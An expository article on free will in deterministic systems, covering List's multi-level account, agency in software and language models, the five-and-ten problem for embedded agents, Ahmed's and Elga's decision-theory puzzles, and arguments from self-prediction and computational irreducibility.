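List calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism" because it combines physical determinism with the open choices that libertarians demand. Sekatskaya and Gebharter argue that it is consistent only as a form of ordinary compatibilism. Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, conclude that this kind of view does not break the deadlock between compatibilists and incompatibilists, even though it seems promising. It agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires the ability to act differently in one's actual circumstances, with the past and the laws held fixed.

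Sekatskaya and Gebharter propose repairing the view by holding fixed the laws and the agent's past as psychology describes it, while letting the microscopic past vary. This is stricter than Taylor and Dennett's appeal to nearby worlds, because the woman's thoughts and desires must be exactly the same until she chooses. The repair makes the view consistent, but it requires giving up the idea, which Fischer defended against Dennett, that her options branch off from the actual past in all its detail.

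Alfred Mele raises a further problem about luck. If the woman's beliefs and desires leave her choice open, her microstate settles it, and she has no control over that. Sekatskaya and Gebharter reply that nobody can choose which brain state underlies a wish for tea, so this lack of control is not unique to List's account. They think freedom depends on whether the action fits her reasons. Tea and coffee both fit them, but she might take the vodka only because a neurological disorder moved her hand. They therefore count tea and coffee as free choices, but not vodka. They admit that nothing in her psychology settles whether she takes tea or coffee, and say that any libertarian account has to accept this. In a deterministic world, though, her physical past does settle it. Her psychology still doesn't decide between the two drinks, and she lacks the open future that was supposed to make up for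 that.

### Whether these options support blame

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that a system can be deterministic at one level and not at a higher one, but doubts that this helps with moral responsibility. A theory can explain what people do without justifying it. An anthropologist may need to cite people's belief in certain gods to explain an ancient ritual, but the explanation does not require the gods to exist. Similarly, economists may need to assume that people have options, but this does not show that those options are enough to make anyone deserve blame.

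According to Wright, List replied in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of agents, so we should judge the conditions for it at that level. Wright agrees that only agents are responsible, but points out that responsibility might still require the physical world to have certain features, such as more than one possible future.

He also gives an example in which physical facts seem to limit what a person can do. On Friday night in London, you think you could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but you stay at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body were always going to be in London on Saturday, and you can't go to Manchester without them. List could object that this argument moves without justification from what is possible for atoms to what is possible for a person.

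To answer this, Wright imagines a deterministic machine that fires single atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green one if it hits the surrounding surface. The machine looks the same before every firing, so on List's definition either light could come on. But once we know the path of an atom that went through, it seems wrong to say that the green light could have come on. List can reply that a lamp is not an agent, and that no theory needs to give it options. This is a fair reply, but it means that the justification for ignoring the microstate has to come from what is special about agents, because the difference between levels is not enough.

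This dispute is less pressing for List than for many defenders of free will because of his view of punishment. In *Mechanical Choices*, he argues that people are responsible for what they do but rejects the idea that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself. He would prefer them to apologise, compensate their victims and repair the damage where they can.

### Gliders, thermostats and chess computers

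If having options depends on how we explain a system, very simple things might seem to qualify. We could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to turn on the heating. A chess computer seems an even better candidate, because it compares the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score.

List answers that we should credit a system with free will only if we can explain it clearly better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. He denies that a thermostat or the chess computer has free will, because we can explain the thermostat as a simple mechanical device and describe the computer as a function that assigns one next position to each board position. A glider also fails this test, because its four-step cycle and the rule already explain its movement.

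The answer is less convincing for the chess computer than for the thermostat. Nobody could list every possible position with the one that follows it, and the obvious way to specify the function is to say that the computer picks the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scores to define the function, we may not have removed choice from the explanation.

List's test also allows that a system could have free will if it were so complex that no explanation without goals and beliefs was practical. But anyone with a fast enough computer can predict a pattern in Life by applying the rule to every cell, and it would be strange if the pattern's free will depended on the speed of our computers. List can avoid this result because he treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone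 can drive. Running the grid would also not explain why the pattern went left rather than right in terms that apply to other situations. But if explanations are only evidence, something about the pattern itself must make it an agent. The obvious candidate is the way it represents and compares its options, which it could do even if its choice were determined at every level.

### Free will in software

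Software also has levels. At a lower level, logic gates perform operations, and at a higher level, a program may have some states that represent the world and others that represent goals. List argues that deterministic logic gates do not rule out free will in a program, just as deterministic neurons would not rule it out in a person. Any free will would belong to the whole system that the computer implements, not to the computer as a physical object.

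Some researchers doubt that language models, programs trained to predict text, have beliefs. A model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and critics have called such models "stochastic parrots". List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs about the world might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons in language models that encode places and times.

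Another objection, from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, is that machines act only as part of a collaboration in which people start and supervise them. List answers that a system could have free will while active and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He does not think such a system would have to be conscious. It would not automatically be morally responsible, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought.

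List sets out criteria but doesn't try to settle whether any existing system meets them. Martela (2025) draws on the same three conditions to argue that "generative agents utilizing large language models have functional free will", which Martela distinguishes from physical free will. List rejects the distinction because it could make functional free will sound like a lesser kind, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. But anyone who accepts Gebharter's objection could use the distinction to agree that a program has goals, compares options and controls what it does, while denying that it could have done anything else.

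Other writers set conditions that current software does not meet. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think a machine could be a moral agent without free will, which they believe requires special internal states found only in humans and perhaps superhuman beings. Manuel and Lenore Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, so no deterministic machine could have it, though they think such a machine could reasonably believe it had free will. List replies that humans would not meet such demands either.

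Language models provide a real example of the two microstates at the fork. A model's words often depend partly on pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic procedure calculates from a starting number called a seed. Two copies of a model given the same instructions and question can give different answers because their seeds differ. If we describe the copies only by their goals and beliefs, both answers were possible. But the seed was not a reason for either answer, and neither copy chose its seed. If we restart one copy with the same seed and change nothing else about the computation, it will give the same answer.

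## How a deterministic agent compares actions it will not take

Suppose someone offers an agent a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and the agent wants as much money as possible. It can choose by following a fixed procedure:

1. List the options, which are taking the 5 and taking the 10.
2. Work out what each would lead to.
3. Rank the results.
4. Carry out the option with the best result.

Every step can be deterministic, and an agent that works this way will always take the 10. To choose it, the agent has to model taking the 5, which it will never do. An agent that always took the bill on the right could skip this modeling, but it would end up with the 5 if someone swapped the bills.

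In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes the procedure for comparing actions as a deterministic mechanism that uses a non-deterministic theory as a tool. The agent's model covers what follows from each action but leaves open which action the agent will take. He thought people feel free because they can observe the stage when they have identified their options but not yet chosen one.

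### Drescher's choice machines

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, calls systems that choose this way "choice machines". He defends the idea in his book *Good and Real* and in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He imagines a simulated world whose program fixes everything that happens. An agent there stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, and it moves right.

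Drescher argues that the agent really does choose, even though the program had already settled what it would do. On his view, choosing is a kind of computation, and the agent gets the fruit because the computation takes place. To deny that it chose because the outcome was settled would be like denying that a computer adds up a list of numbers because the total was settled in advance. Drescher writes that "Inalterability does not imply futility", since an agent that saw no point in comparing its options, on the grounds that nothing can alter the future, would do worse.

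Drescher then extends the point to the past. A state of the universe a billion years ago is "hand-raising" if the laws lead from it to his right hand being up now. If he wants the actual state at that time to have been hand-raising, he only has to raise his hand. This neither changes nor causes anything in the past, but he thinks he has exactly as much choice about whether the state was hand-raising as about whether to raise his hand. The example also works in the Game of Life, even though a grid there can have several possible pasts, because it needs only the forward rule. If a pattern fires at step 500, the starting grid was one that leads to its firing.

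An incompatibilist can use the same comparison to argue that the pattern has no choice about either. Drescher's answer depends on what would be true if the agent acted differently, and he acknowledges that he has no worked-out theory of this counterfactual relation.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains the word "could" by describing how simple planning programs work. Such a program starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions, and builds a set of states to which it has found a route. If it starts in San Jose and finds a route to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley as reachable, even though nobody has made the trip. It labels the actions themselves as available without checking, because the search needs a starting point.

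A search can also rule out options, sometimes many at once. Yudkowsky gives the example of covering a board with dominoes. If the squares are coloured so that each domino must cover one grey square and one yellow one, a board with unequal numbers of the two colours cannot be covered, so there is no need to try any arrangement.

According to Yudkowsky, "I could do that" is what it feels like when the brain's planning process has found a way to do something and has not ruled it out. The process in effect labels the action "possible", and people mistake this label for a feature of the world. When they hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that every action except one should be labeled "impossible", which conflicts with how their options look to them. But the planning process cannot apply that label in advance, because it selects an action only by comparing the options. "I could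 jump off this cliff" can therefore be true in the planning sense even if it is physically impossible that I will jump.

### Free will or the feeling of it

Yudkowsky thinks this is all that choosing requires. Replying to readers of the post, he insists that a choice is real even if the person could not physically have chosen differently. One reader objected that someone who knew no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning some astronomy, the same person could say that Mars could still be anywhere "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different.

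Part of this objection has a good answer. The agent takes the 10 because it compared the two bills, whereas Mars's motion does not result from a comparison of possible positions. This difference explains why we say that agents choose and planets don't, but it does not show that the agent could have taken the 5 with exactly the same program and circumstances.

Yudkowsky's account is also too generous as an account of ability. In Lehrer's example, a person cannot bring himself to take a red sweet. Yudkowsky's account counts him as able to take one, because reaching for the sweet is a basic action and so gets the label automatically. In another respect the account is too strict, because our minds never list most of the things we could do, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in a comment. He suggested looking at the whole space of states that a search might cover, but then "might"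 also needs to be explained.

The search account is more convincing about the feeling of freedom. It explains why options seem open to an agent whose choice is already determined, and why considering them is useful. Both explanations hold only if the agent can work out what would follow from an action it will not take.

### The five-and-ten problem

A player outside a Life grid can try out a move by making it on a copy and running the rule. An embedded agent is in a harder position, because the facts about its world include what the agent itself will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the choice between 5 and 10 dollars to show what can go wrong. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein first noticed the problem, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what its earlier self would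 have committed to doing.)

The trouble is easy to see with probabilities. The usual formula for the probability of a result $B$ given an action $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will not take the 5, the probability of that action is 0. The formula then gives 0 divided by 0, which has no value.

An agent that reasons by logical proof gets an answer, but it may be a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, each of which can refer to the other:

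```
Agent:
  Spend a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form
    "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is x,
     and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is y"
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
  If a proof turns up with x greater than y, take 5.
  Otherwise, take 10.
```

Universe:
  If the agent takes 10, pay 10.
  If the agent takes 5, pay 5.
```

This agent looks certain to take the 10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0". The argument runs as follows:

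1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof.
2. The agent will find a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, so it will take the 5.
3. The universe will then pay 5, which makes the first half of $S$ true.
4. The agent will not take the 10. In the logic the agent uses, a conditional with a false first part is true, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.
5. Therefore, if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.

So far this shows only what would follow if there were a proof. But the agent knows both programs and can go through the same five steps, so it can prove the conclusion in step 5. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 then completes the argument. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it, if ordinary arithmetic proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", then arithmetic also proves the sentence itself. With $\Box S$ for "$S$ is provable", this gives

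$$\Box(\Box S \to S) \to \Box S$$

So $S$ has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, because $S$ is true. "If the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0" is true only because the agent does not take the 10, and "if the agent takes 10, the payoff is a million" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of $S$ a spurious proof. Searching longer does not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find this proof.

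The example is admittedly slightly rigged, because the agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about the two payoffs, shortest first, and takes whichever bill has the higher payoff according to that proof. It will take the 10, since the true payoffs are very easy to prove here. But if we replace the universe with a program that does the same thing in a more complicated way, the spurious proof may be shorter.

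### Proposed repairs

A natural repair is Pearl's surgery on equations, in which the agent would ignore whatever it knows about its own program, replace its output with "take 10", and find that it gets 10. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that an agent could similarly get correct answers by working out how other possible agents would fare in its place. But the agent could not then use the fact that a copy of itself elsewhere will do whatever it does. Demski and Garrabrant add that surgery requires someone to have already divided the world into the agent and everything else, which they consider most of the work. The rule of Life, for example, does not specify where a pattern ends.

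Another suggestion is that no agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This avoids the division by zero, but the agent may still reason badly. Suppose it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that such damage would have many other bad consequences. It will always turn left, even if the road to the right is better.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once, which makes the proof's conclusion false. An agent whose logic proves only truths will therefore never find such a proof. Without one, it cannot prove "if I take 10, I get 0" merely on the grounds that it will not take the 10.

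Benson-Tilsen studied a simple class of agents that know the order in which they search for proofs and have an oracle that tells them whether any sentence is provable. For each action, such an agent tests the possible payoffs one at a time. It is guaranteed the best result only if it tests the highest possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. Readers of a later post by Scott Garrabrant pointed out that some agents with different designs avoid the problem without the rule.

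The post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the problem also arises when an agent learns instead of proving things. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of market in which no efficient trader can make unlimited profits with limited risk. Suppose a rich trader bets that the agent would do badly if it took the 10, and these bets are cancelled whenever the agent takes the 5. The agent trusts the market's probabilities and takes the 5, so the trader loses no money and can repeat the bet in the next round.

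We can prevent this by making the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it can't predict. It then learns what the 10 is worth and takes it nearly every time. But taking an action at random may have different results from taking it habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's character. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, so the applicant would learn that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would never hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

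*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes an agent that faces a long series of decisions and tests rules of thumb, each of which pairs an action with a predicted reward. If a rule's predicted reward is repeatedly higher than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting the rule only if tests show its rewards falling further and further short of its predictions. The rule "take the 10 and expect 10" never falls short, so from some point on the agent must expect at least 10. The agent also must not overestimate its rewards on average, so in the long run it has to take the 10 almost every time.

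This gives the right behaviour, but only over many similar decisions. The theory also leaves the rewards of untaken options undefined, so it does not explain what would have happened if the agent had taken the 5 on a particular occasion.

Some researchers have tried changing the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. Such a logic would block the last step of the five-and-ten argument. Others hoped that genuine facts about untaken actions would have shorter proofs than spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this test gives the wrong answer.

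Demski has since suggested, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that there may be no single correct procedure. On this view, beliefs about untaken actions are like probabilities, which rational people can set differently as long as they follow a few consistency rules. An agent could then prove that it will not take the 10 dollars and still expect to get 10 dollars if it took them. The view permits this sensible expectation but doesn't yet explain why the agent ought to have it.

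People have no trouble taking the ten-dollar bill, even when they know beforehand that they will. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands. Deterministic agents can still choose well, since Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to, but the difficulty shows that Drescher's missing theory is harder to supply than his example of the fruit and the cliff suggests.

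### Betting on the past

Philosophers studying causal decision theory found a similar difficulty. Under this theory, people should choose the action whose effects they expect to be best, and treat as fixed everything they cannot influence. Arif Ahmed argues against it in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with a bet about the distant past.

Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is free to take either of two bets. Both bets are on whether the state of the world on Christmas Day ten million years ago, together with the laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

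| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot influence what happened ten million years ago. If she gives the proposition a probability of $p$, the expected value of Bet 1 is $10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$ dollars, and that of Bet 2 is $p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$ dollars. Bet 1 is nine dollars better whatever $p$ is, so causal decision theory recommends it. But she can also work out before she chooses that she will lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1, because the past did not then determine that she would take Bet 2, and that she will win a dollar if she takes Bet 2, because the past did determine it.

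Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including supporters of causal decision theory. Drescher's reasoning about his raised hand also leads to Bet 2.

Ahmed argues that causal decision theory does not let Suzie ignore winning $10 and losing $10 on the grounds that they are impossible, because it gives each column the same weight whichever bet she is considering.

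Restricting the theory to undetermined choices does not solve the problem either. Suppose that, whichever bet a person takes, there is an 80% chance that the past state favoured that choice. Bet 1 pays $3 if the past favoured Bet 2 and loses $1 otherwise. Bet 2 pays $1 if the past favoured Bet 2 and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is $2 better whichever choice the past favoured, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while those who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

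### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's other case, from *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), concerns the laws of nature. In Adam Elga's version, from *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), you think a certain deterministic theory is probably true. You can endorse the theory by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. You should obviously endorse it.

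Lewis's theory of counterfactuals makes this surprisingly hard to explain. On that theory, if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, a small miracle would have broken the actual laws. Give yourself 1 point for being right and 0 for being wrong:

| Actual situation | If you endorsed the theory | If you denied it |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and you will endorse it | 1 | 1 |
| The theory is true and you will deny it | 0 | 0 |
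| The theory is false | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, denying the theory would take a miracle, so the theory would be false and you would score a point. In the second row, endorsing the theory would take a miracle, so you would be wrong. Denying the theory never scores less than endorsing it and sometimes scores more. Under causal decision theory with Lewis's counterfactuals, you should therefore deny a theory that you believe. Ahmed argues that the only way to avoid this result is to modify causal decision theory so that it entails incompatibilism, which he regards as a reason to reject causal decision theory.

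### Elga's proof and the replies

Elga asks whether a better version of causal decision theory could handle both kinds of case. He considers all theories that value an action by supposing that it happens and averaging over what might then be true. These include most versions of causal decision theory and its main rival, evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world.

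Let $D$ be the deterministic theory. Let $H$ be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with $D$, entails that you raise your hand. Write $P_R$ for probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and $P_K$ for probabilities on the supposition that you keep it down. Elga's proof comes down to four claims:

- To endorse $D$ in the bet on the laws, you need $P_R(D) > P_K(\text{not } D)$.
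- In a second case, you get a large prize if $H$ is true and a small bonus for keeping your hand down. You cannot influence what happened in 1900, so causal decision theory tells you to take the bonus, however small. This requires $P_K(H) \geq P_R(H)$.
- If you raise your hand and $D$ is true, $H$ must be true, so $P_R(H) \geq P_R(D)$.
- If you keep your hand down and $H$ is true, $D$ must be false, so $P_K(\text{not } D) \geq P_K(H)$.

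Putting these together gives

$$P_K(\text{not } D) \geq P_K(H) \geq P_R(H) \geq P_R(D) > P_K(\text{not } D)$$

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. So no theory of this type can give the causal answer about the past and the sensible answer about the laws. Elga, who is attracted to causal decision theory, doesn't say which to give up.

The available replies resemble the compatibilist replies to the consequence argument. A Humean can say that the laws are partly up to you, and so reject the obvious answer about the laws. Someone who thinks the past would have been different if you had acted differently can reject the causal answer about the past. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Ahmed is right about the laws but does not share his intuition about the past.

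Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep causal decision theory but tell people to ignore any outcome that they know would require breaking a law of nature. Suzie then compares losing $1 with winning $1 and takes Bet 2. In ordinary decisions, people don't know which outcomes would require breaking a law, so the advice is unchanged. Sandgren and Williamson accept that a person is able to do something she is determined not to do, and deny only that she should act in the hope of a result that would require different laws. Their proposal works well for bets on the past, but they do not intend it to handle the bet on the laws by itself.

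Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions the assumption that a causal decision theorist must treat Elga's two cases alike. She compares laws to predictors and stresses that what people should do can depend on what they expect themselves to do. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues more generally that some of these puzzles are old ones in a new form, and that others are problems for theories of supposition rather than for causal decision theory.

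These arguments concern which facts Suzie should hold fixed when she considers an action that she may be determined not to perform. They assume that it makes sense to advise her, and they don't prove that she lacks free will. Compatibilists cannot simply answer "the past and the laws", although most people would hold both fixed without thinking about it.

### Whether deliberation requires open options

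Peter van Inwagen argues that we cannot deliberate about whether to do something unless we believe we are able to do it and able not to. He imagines a person in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked, but has no idea which. This person seems unable to deliberate about which door to leave by, although he can deliberate about which one to try. If van Inwagen is right, people who deny that anyone has free will contradict themselves whenever they deliberate, and so do determinists who think determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise.

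Tomis Kapitan and Derk Pereboom think that deliberation requires less. Kapitan holds that a deliberating person only has to regard each option as open relative to what she already believes, so that nothing she takes for granted settles which one she will choose. Pereboom adds that she must believe her deliberation will be effective, meaning that she would normally do whichever action she judged best. This explains the case of the two doors, because the person in the room doesn't know which door is locked but also doesn't believe that deciding to leave by a particular door would get him through it. A determinist choosing between two bills can satisfy both conditions. She can believe that her choice is already determined without knowing what it is, and she can believe that she will take whichever bill she decides on.

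Yudkowsky likewise says that people can decide only by passing through a state in which they do not yet know what they will decide. The five-and-ten problem gives this some support, since a proof about its own choice ruins the agent's comparison, and the chicken rule works by preventing the agent from finding such proofs. But the person who already knows that she will take the 10 can still see that the 5 is worth less, even though she may have nothing left to deliberate about. Comparing options therefore need not depend on ignorance of which one she will choose.

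Van Inwagen could reply that most people who deliberate believe that they could act either way, and not merely that they don't know what they will do. That may well be true, but their belief could still be false, as it was for Locke's contented man, who believed that he could leave a room that was in fact locked.

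## Whether a deterministic agent can be predicted, and what follows

A determinist can deliberate about which of two bills to take as long as she does not know which one she will choose. In a deterministic world, though, somebody else might predict her choice and tell her. If she always does the opposite of what people predict, the prediction will be wrong, even though the laws and the earlier state of the world determined what she did.

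A very simple device can do the same. The "not" circuit in Life turns each glider in an incoming stream into a gap, and each gap into a glider. Suppose a pattern elsewhere on the grid has to predict whether the circuit's next output will be a glider, and has to announce its prediction to the circuit by sending a glider for "yes" or a gap for "no". If it announces "yes", no glider comes out, and if it announces "no", one does. With 1 for a glider and 0 for a gap, the circuit turns an announcement $p$ into the output $1-p$. A correct announcement would have to satisfy

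$$p = 1 - p$$

and neither 0 nor 1 does. A circuit that copied its input would make every announcement correct.

A prediction can still be right as long as it never reaches the circuit. A player watching from outside can see a glider heading for the circuit, apply the rule and write down that nothing will come out. The pattern that signalled "yes" could also store the correct answer in its own memory.

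In 1960, the brain scientist Donald MacKay used this kind of case to defend free will. Suppose an observer predicts a woman's choice from the complete state of her brain. If she hears the prediction and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state that the observer used, so the prediction may not hold. MacKay concluded that she would not be bound to accept any prediction of her choice as inevitable, even if her brain is deterministic. This limits what the observer can tell her, but the observer can still predict her choice correctly if she doesn't hear the prediction.

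The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined someone who has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction for herself and then does the opposite. Keeping the prediction secret would not stop her. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both people would have time to finish their calculations. Each has to calculate what the other will calculate, so giving either of them more time may give the other more to work out.

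### Predictors inside and outside the world

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish two kinds of predictability. Determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of its future states, but not that a predictor inside the universe could. Better instruments would not remove this limit, because an embedded predictor's announcement is itself an event in the world it is predicting, and a contrary device responds to that announcement by doing the opposite.

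In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) asks what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intelligence had to reveal its prediction to such a device. No law would have to be broken. If the intelligence is part of the world, the laws determine its announcement too. So in every history they allow, unless the device malfunctions, the intelligence announces something false, stays silent or fails to finish in time. Ismael also uses the case to argue against the idea that laws govern events. The device alone does not seem to establish this, because the "not" circuit works equally well on a computer whose program contains the Life rule from the beginning.

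In an earlier book chapter, *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) invites readers to adopt a policy of acting against any prediction they hear about themselves. Most people think nothing would stop them from adopting this policy and carrying it out. She argues that this kind of freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. The "not" circuit, which outputs the opposite of its input, supports her argument but also shows how little this freedom requires. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) goes further, arguing that the paradox is irrelevant to free will because it shows only that one cannot predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. People differ from the circuit because they can abandon the policy when following it would harm them, but that difference has nothing to do with whether anyone can predict them.

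### No program can predict every decider

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, replaces the announcement with a calculation. He treats anything that makes yes-or-no decisions by following rules as a program, which he calls a decider. We can give every decider a number and every question a number, and a decider may answer "yes", answer "no" or go on calculating forever. Lloyd adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument runs as follows:

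1. Suppose there is a program $P$ that always says correctly what decider $d$ will do with question $k$, including whether it will ever answer.
2. Build a new decider, $C$. Given question $k$, it uses $P$ to find out what decider $k$ will do with question $k$. If $P$ says "yes", $C$ answers "no". If $P$ says "no" or "never answers", $C$ answers "yes".
3. Since $C$ is a program, it has a number, $c$. Give it question $c$.
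4. $C$ now uses $P$ to find out what $C$ itself will do, and then does something else.
5. So $P$ is wrong about $C$, and no program can do what we supposed $P$ could do.

Like Scriven's contrary person, $C$ obtains the prediction without anyone announcing it. A program may predict many deciders correctly, but no program can predict all of them. There is also no general way to tell beforehand which decisions are predictable. Lloyd adds that even a program allowed some mistakes must sometimes fail, though better programs can fail less often.

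This result depends on giving deciders unlimited time. In Life, no program can determine for every starting grid whether a certain pattern will ever release a glider. But we can find out whether it will do so by step 500 by applying the rule 500 times.

### Prediction can take longer than the decision

Lloyd's second result is about decisions with a deadline. Each decider has at most $T$ steps, where $T$ depends on the lengths of its program and the question. If it has not answered by then, that counts as "no", just as a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight. With this limit, anyone can predict a decider by running a copy for $T$ steps, but there may be a quicker way.

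Let $f(d,k)$ be the answer that decider $d$ gives to question $k$ within the limit, and suppose that one program can always work out $f$ within the same limit. Define a new decider by

$$g(k) = \text{not } f(k,k)$$

Reversing the answer takes hardly any extra work, so $g$ also meets the limit and is one of the deciders that $f$ covers. When $g$ is given its own number as the question, its answer must be $f(g,g)$, because $f$ is correct about every decider. But $g$ is defined to answer "not $f(g,g)$". This contradiction shows that any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. A rigorous proof has to allow for the extra work of reversing the answer. Lloyd takes this method of proof from a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

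Lloyd's proof shows that any method for predicting every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. It does not support his stronger conclusion that nobody can ever predict a person's decision faster than the person makes it. For example, a pattern that counts to a million and then always fires can be predicted in far fewer steps. Lloyd gives a human example himself. At a restaurant in Santa Fe where he and his wife used to have lunch, he would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but he always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

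The theorem also concerns steps of computation, not seconds, so a faster machine could finish first even if it took more steps. Scott Aaronson (2013) points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a single program can simulate any decider that takes at most $n^2$ steps on a question of length $n$, using only about $n^{2.0001}$ steps. So the theorem does not rule out Alice predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he has.

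The results matter more for self-prediction, since a decider that can simulate any program, including its own, must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future decisions. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free, and he proposes a test with four questions. Am I a decider? Do I reason in a way that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and that of others, at least partly? Can I predict my own decisions? He expects anyone who honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last to believe they have free will. A thermostat fails the test because it cannot model itself. A phone's operating system could pass, given enough memory, and Lloyd stresses that it would not have to be conscious to do so. The test concerns whether something is likely to regard itself as free, and he leaves it to compatibilists and incompatibilists to decide whether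 that belief is true.

### Wolfram's irreducible computations

A glider on an empty grid moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can calculate how far it will have moved after four million steps without running the grid. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if it has no such shortcut and essentially the only way to find its result is to carry it out. He writes that the parts of our brains presumably follow definite laws, but that their combined behaviour is probably irreducible, and that this irreducibility is "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will".

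Wolfram compares the brain to a cellular automaton whose behaviour is so complicated that an observer might say it "just decides to do this or that", although every cell follows a simple rule. He thinks willed behaviour needs some consistency over short periods as well as unpredictability, since nobody attributes a random muscle twitch to the will. He finds this consistency in automata that produce lasting structures, such as the Game of Life, but not in those that look random throughout.

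It can be hard to tell whether a shortcut exists. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, devised in the 1980s, stores how blocks of cells develop and reuses the results, so it can skip enormous numbers of steps on grids with enough repetition. Wolfram's book gives no exact definition of irreducibility, but Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient program for $f(n)$ must in effect also compute $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on up to $f(n-1)$. If $f(n)$ is the grid at step $n$, the program must in effect compute every earlier grid. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, note that it is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

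Even with a good definition, the explanation may account only for how things seem. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, whom Krumm and Müller quote, calls it "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong", because a will that appears free may not be free. Wolfram invites this objection when he says that if we could readily predict a system, this would show that its behaviour was determined and therefore not free. The behaviour of his cellular automaton is determined whether or not we can predict it. If being determined rules out freedom, the automaton is not free, even if there is no shortcut for predicting what it will do.

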